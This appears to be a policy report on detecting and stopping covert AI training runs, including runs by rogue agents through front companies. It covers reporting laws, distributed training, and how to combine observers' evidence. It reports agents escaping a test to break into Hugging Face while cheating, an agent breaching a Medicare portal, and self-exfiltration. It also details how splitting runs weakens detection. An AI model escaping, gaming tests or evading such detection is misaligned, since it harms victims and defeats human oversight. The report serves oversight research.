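The United States briefly had a reporting duty better suited to finding clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government if they were training or planning to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and who owned and held the weights. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

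A separate part of the order required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired or held a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not the owner ever released a model. But a cluster that fast needs 25 times as many chips as the hypothetical warehouse holds, and a site that large is hard to miss anyway. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced it.

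California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whether or not they put it on the market. Huxiu points out that the FLOP total includes later retraining, and Pistillo notes that the law explicitly mentions risks from a developer's internal use of its models. SB 53 is therefore clearer on unreleased models than the EU's law is.

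California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce a training run. They must publish information when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to these large developers. A new front company would have far too little revenue to count as one.

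New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Huxiu adds that developing a model triggers regulation under an Illinois act, though the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on release.

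China does not appear to require developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments and registration for some services offered to the public. They exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, and this exemption would cover almost any covert developer.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed | What developers must report about training | Status in December 2026 |
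|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 for 90 days | Expected or actual compute, within two weeks | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US executive order, models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 for 90 days | Current and planned training | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US executive order, clusters | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 100,000 in one cluster | Location and computing power | Revoked in January 2025 |
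| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 for 90 days | No notice of individual runs | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 for 90 days | No notice of individual runs | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | None | None | Nothing before a public release | In force since August 2023 |

### What a threshold can still do

Like income tax, a duty to report can be useful even if some people lie, because failing to report is itself a breach. An investigator who found an unreported run covered by the EU's law would only have to show that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that the developer sent no notice, not that the model was dangerous. Rental and electricity records could provide good evidence of the compute used if the run was well above the threshold.

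With a threshold in place, an honest cloud provider could also ask any customer that wanted 3,300 H100s for three months whether it had notified the Commission. A legitimate developer could show its notice or explain why it didn't need one, while a front company would have to invent an answer that someone could later check. However, the notification rule doesn't require suppliers to ask, and a customer could reply that it had no plans to release a model in Europe.

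The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of wages, which employers report separately, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports. Reporting under the EU's compute threshold is more like the second case, because no one else has to confirm the developer's figure. If compute owners had to report the same runs independently, a missing notice from a developer would be much easier to spot.

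Fines are a weak deterrent for a front company. The 3 percent limit exceeds €15 million only if annual turnover is above €500 million, so a new company would face at most €15 million. That is less than the roughly $24 million it would pay to rent the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company might have no money left by the time the Commission imposed the fine. A human director who knew about the run might still worry about personal consequences, especially if investigators also found fraud, but one who didn't know about it would not be deterred.

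A rogue agent can't be fined or imprisoned. An order to withdraw its model would work only if some person or company controlled the weights and obeyed. Investigators could use other laws to seize the machines or cut off the electricity. They would have to rely on those laws for the hypothetical warehouse in Texas, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is below the California and New York thresholds and the EU's law would probably not apply.

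The duty to report serious incidents may be more useful against a rogue agent than the compute threshold, because it applies to the laboratory that lost control of the agent. The European Commission considers the duty to cover the theft of a model's weights, including when the model copies itself out. The laboratory is a known company that can pay a fine, and its report could reach the AI Office before the agent had rented any chips.

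So far, this duty has worked unevenly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But researchers revealed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a Commission spokesman then confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A laboratory whose agent escaped without causing obvious damage might therefore decide it had nothing to report.

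## How spreading a run over many sites changes its visibility

Satellite searches, electricity rules and most customer checks cover one building or account at a time. Developers can now train a single model on chips in several places, so a run that would stand out in one building might attract little attention if split across twenty. But distributed training uses extra compute, sends data between the sites and involves more people, which gives observers other things to look for.

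### Why training usually stays in one place

In an ordinary run, the chips pool their corrections after each step. Every weight has its own correction, so the exchange can involve as much data as the whole model. Links between the servers in a cluster carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). An internet connection of a few hundred megabits per second is about a thousand times slower. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

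The main solution is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which researchers published in 2023, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps. The sites then combine what they have learned:

new shared weights = old shared weights + average of the sites' changes

If sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less of it, and DiLoCo reports only a small loss in performance. Sites can reduce the traffic further by rounding the changes and sending only the largest. Other groups divide the model so that each participant holds only some of its layers. Those participants have to exchange data constantly, but Avraham and colleagues compress it about a hundredfold.

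The copies of the model become different between exchanges, so averaging them works less well than keeping them identical. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster for the same result.

The loss may be smaller with newer methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on standard tests, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the separated sites ran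 at about the same speed as chips in one data centre, while conventional training across the same distances was more than ten times slower.

### What developers have trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own distant clusters, as Google did, and communities that pool their chips over the internet. The communities' results are a better guide to what many small sites can achieve.

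The largest completed run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could join, though each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200 chips. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a model with more parameters, but its developers stopped training after two days because of the cost. The table compares the training compute of these runs with that of two others, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

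| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once, with 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 at once on average, at least 70 in all | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330, mostly with consumer chips | 63% of a central cluster's |
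| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 chips in five data centres | 65% of a central cluster's speed |

The first two efficiency figures count only the time lost waiting for exchanges. They leave out any loss from averaging the copies, which is partly why they look better than the other two.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to progress here. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about one seven-hundredth of the compute, and Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a trillion-parameter successor to Covenant-72B, but the model in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, from the same network, has only 10 billion.

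Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B used about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and roughly 1/1,900 of GPT-6 Astra's.

Even a modest conventional cluster can handle a larger training run than Covenant-72B's. In August 2026, the open project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times what Covenant-72B used. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the planned end of pretraining. Since 792 chips in one place would be enough for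 a run of this size, a developer would have little reason to accept the extra difficulty of spreading them out.

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training a leading model over the internet is probably feasible, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 but still used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading runs. If both kinds of run kept growing at the same rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Their growth seems to have been much slower since then, because Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, an earlier internet run with 40 billion parameters.

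To estimate how large such networks could become, Epoch AI compared them with other projects that pool computers. At its peak, Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for AI hardware that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, these comparisons mainly concern how many strangers would contribute machines. A well-funded front company could pay for its chips, so the small size of volunteer runs is weak evidence of what it could do.

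Another Epoch AI study, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, examines a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that uses 10 GW at 23 sites in the eastern United States. It is about supplying enough power for training and is not evidence about hidden runs. The sites would be near gas power plants and communicate over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

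That study shows that very large runs can be possible across distant sites, but it assumes that companies would build the sites openly. Each site would use at least 300 MW, thirty times the rough limit for satellite searches. The companies would also need permits to lay fibre across several states.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided into parts

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. With no loss of efficiency, a developer could divide it among seven sites of 5,000 chips or 65 sites of 500. But if the compute needed rises by a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, the developer needs more chips, and therefore still more sites:

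chips needed = 32,500 × (number of sites)^0.195

| | One site | Sites of 5,000 | Sites of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites, no efficiency loss | 1 | 7 | 65 |
| Number of sites, with the loss | 1 | 10 | 180 |
| Total H100s, with the loss | 32,500 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Average power per site | 39 MW | 6 MW | 0.6 MW |
| Total rent at $3.39 an hour | $240 million | $370 million | $660 million |

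The right-hand column is very uncertain, because the pattern comes from experiments with about eight sites. Google's results suggest a smaller loss. Cruz, who is developing a rival method, thinks adding sites with full copies of the model brings diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen.

| Trace | Sites of 5,000 | Sites of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Weakens | Almost disappears |
| Electricity | Weakens at each site, total grows | Weakens much more at each site, total grows further |
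| Chip purchases | Smaller orders, larger total | Much smaller orders, much larger total |
| Provider account | Weakens slightly | Weakens a great deal |
| Network traffic between sites | Grows | Grows |
| Payments | Smaller, but more of them | Much smaller, with many more of them |

Spreading a run over many sites hides its buildings more than it hides other signs of the run. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 8.5 MW of power, and satellite searches are untested on sites of that size. A site with 500 would have cooling equipment similar to a supermarket's.

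The undivided run would need an electricity supply of about 55 MW, which is above both NERC's proposed limit and FERC's. None of the smaller sites would reach either limit, but even 500 H100s would normally exceed the EU's lower limit.

The rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues looked for should still be present at each site, but inspectors would need a fast meter at every site to detect it. Some methods of training across sites also add a slower rhythm. Participants in Covenant-72B computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. If several warehouses paused together every 21 minutes, a utility might infer that they were linked. Methods that exchange data while the chips keep computing would make that pattern fainter.

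If a run were spread over many sites, chip sellers would see smaller orders. Hardware equivalent to 5,000 H100s costs about $120 million, the size of the order that prompted Nvidia to visit a buyer's site in the smuggling case involving "William". An order for 500 would cost about $12 million and might not prompt a visit. Spreading the run would have much less effect on a system that tracked every chip.

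The smaller the order, the more customers of that size a cloud provider has to check. CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied at most 170 customers with 5,000 chips each, or 1,700 with 500 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run among providers to "structuring", in which money launderers split a large sum into amounts too small for a bank to report. Banks have long looked for structuring, but one cloud provider can't see what a customer rents from another. The US remote access rule partly addresses this by counting networked data centres together.

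The clearest trace that distribution adds is network traffic between sites. In a run at a single site, the model updates stay inside the building. A link running constantly at the 0.84 gigabits per second in Google's simulation would carry about 9 terabytes a day. An internet provider could see how much data each site sent, when, and where it went, even if it couldn't read the contents. Online backups and video services also move a lot of data, so volume alone would not be suspicious, but regular exchanges among the same few addresses might be. In Covenant-72B, participants passed their updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, so a single company handled traffic from all of them.

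Rent for 90 days would be about $37 million for a site with 5,000 chips and $3.7 million for a site with 500. The smaller sum is close to the $3.5 million of computing that Charles Parks obtained by fraud from two providers. Smaller payments would each look more ordinary, but their total would be larger, and more banks, landlords and suppliers would have records of them.

### Whether more sites mean more chances to notice

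In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that spreading a run over many sites defeats a search for large ones. Without restrictions, developers would probably keep using a few large data centres. A ban on large runs would give violators a reason to spread the work out, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A simulation study in the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart also work, finds that runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are possible on hardware that does not trigger monitoring requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the physical signs of leading training runs could fade within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

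The argument on the other side is that every extra site creates more people who might report it. If each site has the same independent chance of being noticed, the chance that somebody notices at least one is:

1 − (1 − chance per site)^(number of sites)

Suppose observers had a 30 percent chance of noticing the undivided run. If the run were split over ten sites, they would have the same chance of finding at least one site if the chance per site were 3.5 percent. With 180 sites, the chance per site would only need to be 0.2 percent. So splitting the run makes observers less likely to find some part of it only if the chance per site falls below these levels.

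Spreading a run over many small sites may well make a report less likely. More people deal with the sites in total, but hardly anyone who deals with a 500-chip site has a reason to report it. Finding one site also reveals less. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that the operator of a small site could deny doing anything prohibited. Closing one of 180 sites would remove less than 1 percent of the chips, and the newer training methods are designed to survive such losses. Pluralis-8B, for example, kept training through 607 departures. To stop a divided run, investigators would have to follow the traffic or payments from the first site to the others.

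The organisers of the volunteer runs publish dashboards and blockchain records because they need to recruit strangers and, in Covenant-72B, to reward them. Nobody had to detect these runs, so their visibility is weak evidence of whether a covert run would be noticed. A front company that owned or rented every site would not need to advertise.

Governments could try to make distributed training harder as well as detect it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the model each could hold. Methods that divide the model among participants would weaken this limit. The paper also considers a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would require more intrusive tracking. Another option it considers is asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though it says a competent adversary might evade these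 checks.

Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections between groups of chips at known sites, so that each group could answer users' questions but not efficiently exchange training updates with the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites doubts about such restrictions, because large-scale training can now run on about a hundredth of the bandwidth it once needed.

A field trial could test how much less likely small sites are to be discovered than large ones. With a government's permission, testers would set up ordinary-looking sites with 500 and 5,000 chips, then count how many landlords, utilities, sellers and banks asked questions or reported them. They could compare the results with the 0.2 and 3.5 percent in the example. Internet providers could also use traffic from consenting participants in volunteer runs to measure how often software recognises distributed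 training and how often it wrongly flags backups or video.

The other missing measurement is the efficiency loss when dozens of sites, each with hundreds or thousands of chips, train one large model. If the loss were close to zero, the run with 500-chip sites would need 32,500 chips instead of 90,000, and the total hardware, electricity and rent would be no larger than for a single site.

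## Who could put the signs together, and how quickly

By the time a front company starts a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP, its landlord, bank, electricity company and chip seller may each have a file on it. No single file shows that the company is training a large model. To catch the run before it ends, someone would have to compare several of them.

### Who holds which records

The table lists the main observers, mostly as things stand in the United States.

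| Observer | What it holds | Its reason to look | Whom it may or must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Customer's name, address, requested capacity, meter readings | Grid planning, theft, unpaid bills | Grid planners, for large loads; police, if it suspects theft |
| Landlord | Lease, plans for alterations | Rent, damage, fire risk | May call the police or fire service |
| Chip seller | Quantity, buyer, delivery address | Export law, checks on very large orders | Export authorities, when a sale needs a licence |
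| Cloud provider | Contract, GPU-hours, layout of the chips | Credit risk, abuse, the remote access rule | Export authorities, when a customer's parent company makes a licence necessary |
| Bank | Payments, declared owners | Money-laundering law | Must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury |
| AI regulator | Notices and answers from developers it knows | Enforcing its own rules | Other authorities, within limits |
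| Intelligence agency | Intercepted messages, human sources, secret images | Its government's priorities | Its own government |
| AI company | Logs of its agents, its schedule of chip use | Security, shortage of chips | Must report some serious incidents to the EU and California |
| Independent researchers | Satellite images, permits, estimates of chip sales | Curiosity, funding | Anyone, by publishing |
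| Hired workers | What they see in the building | Usually none beyond the job | May tell the police, the press or the EU's AI Office |

Only the bank has a general duty to report a mere suspicion. An American bank has 30 days to file a report after it detects a suspicious transaction, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and it must not tell the customer. The Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, or more than 12,000 a day, so one about a young company that buys a lot of computers would not stand out.

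American banks are allowed to share suspicions about money laundering with each other. Utilities, chip sellers and cloud providers have no similar arrangement for training runs. A chip seller doesn't normally ask the utility whether the delivery address has enough power for the order, and the utility doesn't ask which chips a customer has bought. In Texas, confidentiality rules would discourage utilities from sharing what large customers tell them.

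The police could collect all these records, but first they need grounds to suspect a crime. The evidence that might provide those grounds is spread among organisations that would mostly hand it over only after an investigation had begun.

One remedy would be an office that received and compared all the records, but it would also have a detailed view of thousands of innocent businesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and others, warns that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. A narrower scheme might require a seller, utility or provider to report only customers that met a published test, such as a company less than a year old that acquired more than 1,000 AI chips. This would miss some cases, but most businesses would not be reported.

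### Why one sign rarely leads to action

Suppose that one of 10,000 candidate sites hosts a covert run. That number is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Only some of these could host a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but factories and cryptocurrency mines would also be candidates.

Suppose a test catches 90 percent of covert sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. Catching 90 percent is demanding. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, and they have a legal right to enter the sites they inspect.

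The test would probably flag the covert site, along with about 100 innocent ones. The chance that any particular flagged site is the covert one is therefore less than 1 percent. A second sign changes this a great deal:

odds after a sign = odds before × (chance of the sign at a covert site ÷ chance at an innocent site)

Each sign here multiplies the odds by 90. The results below assume that the signs are independent and that investigators pursue only sites that show all of them.

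| Signs required | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the covert site | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

An investigator who requires both signs has about two sites to visit instead of a hundred, but is more likely to miss the covert site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. This is true if investigators follow up every site that fails *either* test. In this example, they would then catch the covert site 99 percent of the time but also have about 200 false leads.

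Two signs are often less independent than they look. A bitcoin mine has a flat electricity load, large cooling equipment and a hot roof, so it could fail three tests for the same reason. If 30 of the 100 innocent sites that failed the first test also failed the second, the chance that a site failing both was covert would be under 3 percent, not 45 percent. A payment record or a worker's account would help more than another heat measurement, because a mine would be less likely to produce the same result.

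Most real signs are also much weaker than this test. A new company with unexplained funding, an unusually large chip order and a sudden flat power load might each be ten times as common among covert sites as among innocent ones, though these ratios are guesses. Any one of these signs would raise the chance that a site is covert from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which is too low to justify a search warrant. All three together would raise it to about 1 in 11 if the signs are independent, which would easily justify a visit or a phone call. But a bank would know about the funding, a chip seller about the order and a utility about the load.

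### The chance of noticing a run in time

A three-month run gives observers several chances. If they have the same independent chance *p* of noticing it each week, the formula used for a run split over many sites also gives the chance that they notice it within *n* weeks:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A run of 90 days lasts about 13 weeks.

| Weekly chance | Within 4 weeks | Within 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 12% |
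| 5% | 19% | 49% |
| 10% | 34% | 75% |
| 20% | 59% | 95% |

To have a 90 percent chance of noticing the run before it ends, observers would need about a 16 percent chance of noticing it each week. At that rate, they would have only about a 50 percent chance of noticing it in the first four weeks.

False alarms add up in the same way. A test that flagged 1 percent of innocent sites each week would flag about 1,200 of the 10,000 at least once in 13 weeks, if its errors were independent.

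The formula probably overstates the chance of noticing a long run, because a site that goes unnoticed in week one often does so for reasons that still apply in week ten. Suppose half of covert sites have a curious neighbour or a suspicious supplier, and observers have a 10 percent chance of noticing each of these sites in any given week. The other half have neither and go unnoticed indefinitely. The average chance in the first week is 5 percent, from which the formula gives 49 percent over 13 weeks and 93 percent over a year. The actual chances in this example are 37 percent and 50 percent.

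In power-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. If the recordings were independent, almost no run would escape detection in all 288 recordings made in a day, yet 13 percent did. Part of the difference comes from the stricter standard of evidence in the day-long test, but some runs were also consistently harder to detect than others.

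Dependence between observers can also make detection more likely. A utility that has doubts about a customer may check the meter more often, and one newspaper article could prompt a bank, a landlord and a fire inspector to recheck their own files. The weekly chance of detection is also unlikely to stay constant. Most of the people who deal with a new site do so while the company is leasing the building, buying chips and arranging power, so the site may be most likely to attract attention before the run starts.

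### How outsiders learned of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and said it had finished training the model the previous August. If the training took 90 to 100 days, it began around May 2022, about ten months before the announcement. Rumours circulated before then, and OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts early access to test the model. But the public had no confirmation until OpenAI announced the model, months too late for anyone to stop the run.

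OpenAI did not disclose the hardware it used to train GPT-4. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the training had used about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Servers for that many chips can draw about 20 MW, twice the rough limit for satellite searches.

In September 2023 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft's data centres near Des Moines, Iowa, had taken in about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. That was about 6 percent of all the water used in the district. Few people in Iowa knew that GPT-4 had any connection with the site until a Microsoft executive mentioned it in a speech. The local water utility had held accurate figures for more than a year by the time of the AP report, but nobody had a reason to link them to a particular model.

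DeepSeek revealed DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 by publishing the model and a technical report. The GPU-hours in that report correspond to about 57 days on its 2,048 chips, so training must have begun by the end of October. Outsiders already knew that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek owned thousands of AI chips, but they did not know what this cluster was doing. Even after the report came out, people took a while to recognize its significance. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025, a month after DeepSeek had disclosed how little compute it used and a week after it released a second model built on V3.

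Both cases suggest that outsiders don't notice large runs by default. They are weaker evidence of how well a search would work, because no one was searching and neither developer had to report its training. OpenAI also benefited from a famous partner whose data centres raised no questions. A front company in a leased warehouse would look stranger to the people who dealt with it, though far fewer people would have heard of it. Past cases can't be used to calculate an average delay for hidden runs, because a run that its developer never announced would not be on the record.

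### How news of the 2026 agent incidents travelled

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long it can take to pass on a warning even when the company responsible has the evidence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of them, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament that give an unusually complete account. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

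| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

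A 90-day training run that began on the day of the breach would have ended on 17 September, two days before the news reached the Prime Minister's office.

The longest delay was inside OpenAI, which found the breach only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company then took 29 days to tell the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the wait, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI's message sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, then took eight more days to reach the top of government. An established channel between AI companies and the Australian authorities could have shortened the last two delays, but not the first.

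The other incident became public faster. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had confirmed the breach by 28 July, so the public learned of it within four weeks. Bastians and Herbosch add that OpenAI told the AI Office.

A hidden run would be easier to catch than either break-in because it lasts for months instead of hours, but harder in other ways. OpenAI kept records of what its agents did, had a security team to review them, and chose to tell the victims. A front company would keep its records to itself, and an agent that had left its developer's systems would no longer appear in the developer's logs. The Medicare breach also had a clear victim, while a run on chips that a front company had bought might have no victim to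 complain.

### What informants and spies could add

Researchers who study AI agreements give a lot of weight to information from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six main layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. It treats satellite images, public information and financial audits only as supplements. The layers that rely on people work best when the team is large.

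OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a secret run, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent with 287 people and 10 percent with ten.

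Ten may be about right for a run that AI agents manage through a front. Baker and his co-authors accept that automation could weaken these methods, but they expect people to keep building and maintaining data centres. They list construction and security staff, suppliers, and people who work in procurement, finance and law among the likely informants on undeclared clusters. At the hypothetical warehouse, the technician who replaces failed chips would see the most, but would need some reason to find the work suspicious.

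Rewards might encourage people to report a hidden cluster. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their tips lead to, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. A front company might have little money left to pay a fine, so a government would probably have to fund rewards for tips about hidden clusters itself.

Experts disagree about how useful informants would be, even against states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and his colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. The more cautious view fits a rogue AI agent better, because copies of the agent would do most of the engineering work.

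Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, break into computers and obtain records abroad. Baker and his co-authors note that international nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national agencies. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that spying alone is of limited use for checking what another state computes. They expect it to reveal the broad shape of a programme, such as investment in chips and power. A single warehouse with a few thousand chips is small by comparison.

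Intelligence work can also be slow. According to American officials, Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor in 2001, but they became confident that it was a reactor only in 2007, after obtaining photographs from inside. Reactors take years to build, so Israel still had time to bomb it before it started operating. Detection that slow would come too late to stop a training run.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap for agencies to collect but will also flood the world with false information, making human sources more important. A training run by a rogue AI agent would offer very few human sources. Its communications may be its weak point, because the agent would have to instruct its front, pay suppliers and reach its machines over networks that other people own.

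All these methods work better if somebody is looking, and most proposals assume that governments would agree to do so. No such agreement exists, and no government appears to have announced a search for training runs by rogue agents, so discovery would currently depend on someone finding the run by chance while doing another job. *Introducing Plan A* gives the 98.5 percent estimate, but *additional research for plan a* expresses caution about hidden projects. It reports that many of the team had different intuitions and that they still have "substantial uncertainty" about their modelling.

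### Stopping a run after discovery

A cloud provider could probably act fastest. Contracts commonly allow it to suspend an account at once if the customer has committed fraud, broken the terms or created a security risk. A false name or an invented business purpose could be enough. If the account looked genuine and the customer paid its bills, the provider would have to decide whether its suspicions justified losing the customer and perhaps facing a lawsuit.

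Nobody can shut down a privately owned site so easily. A utility can disconnect a building that is dangerous or a customer who steals power or doesn't pay, usually after giving notice, but it has no general right to disconnect a customer over what they are computing. A landlord has to go through the courts to evict a tenant. Police can enter and seize machines with a warrant, but to get one they must show a judge probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. Training a model in Texas is not a crime in itself, so investigators would have to look for fraud, money laundering, software theft or a break-in to someone else's computers. A rogue agent may well have committed one of these to get its money. The AI Office can order a known company to withdraw a model, but it can't raid a warehouse.

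Even with an agreement in place, governments would need a plan for doubtful cases. Baker and his co-authors suggest first requesting an explanation, then moving on to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that some or all of the suspect's machines stay off while they investigate.

The cost of such a pause depends on the false-alarm rate. Leaving 3,300 H100s idle for a week costs about $1.9 million at the rental price used earlier. If each site in the 10,000-site example had that many chips, pausing every site that failed the single test would cost innocent owners about $190 million a week. Pausing only sites that failed two independent tests would cost them about $2 million a week, which a government could afford to repay.

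Harack and colleagues rate agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies as impossible to verify today and only "maybe" possible after five years of serious effort. A government acting on its own territory doesn't need to verify anyone else's compliance, so it could prepare much sooner. It could decide in advance which agency takes the call, which court hears an urgent request and which engineer turns off the power.

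Speed matters because a run produces usable models before it ends. Training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP passes DeepSeek-V3's training compute after about 30 days. The checkpoint from that day would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, because developers usually adjust the weights in smaller and smaller steps towards the end of a run, and then train the model further to follow instructions. But a short extra stage of training can recover much of the difference. Observers with a 5 percent chance of noticing the run each week would have less than a one in five chance of noticing it in time to stop it before that point.

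A run that investigators find halfway through has used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 6 to 12 months, stopping the run then sets the developer back by about that long compared with letting it finish. The delay is useful, but the developer would still have a capable model if it had already copied a checkpoint elsewhere.

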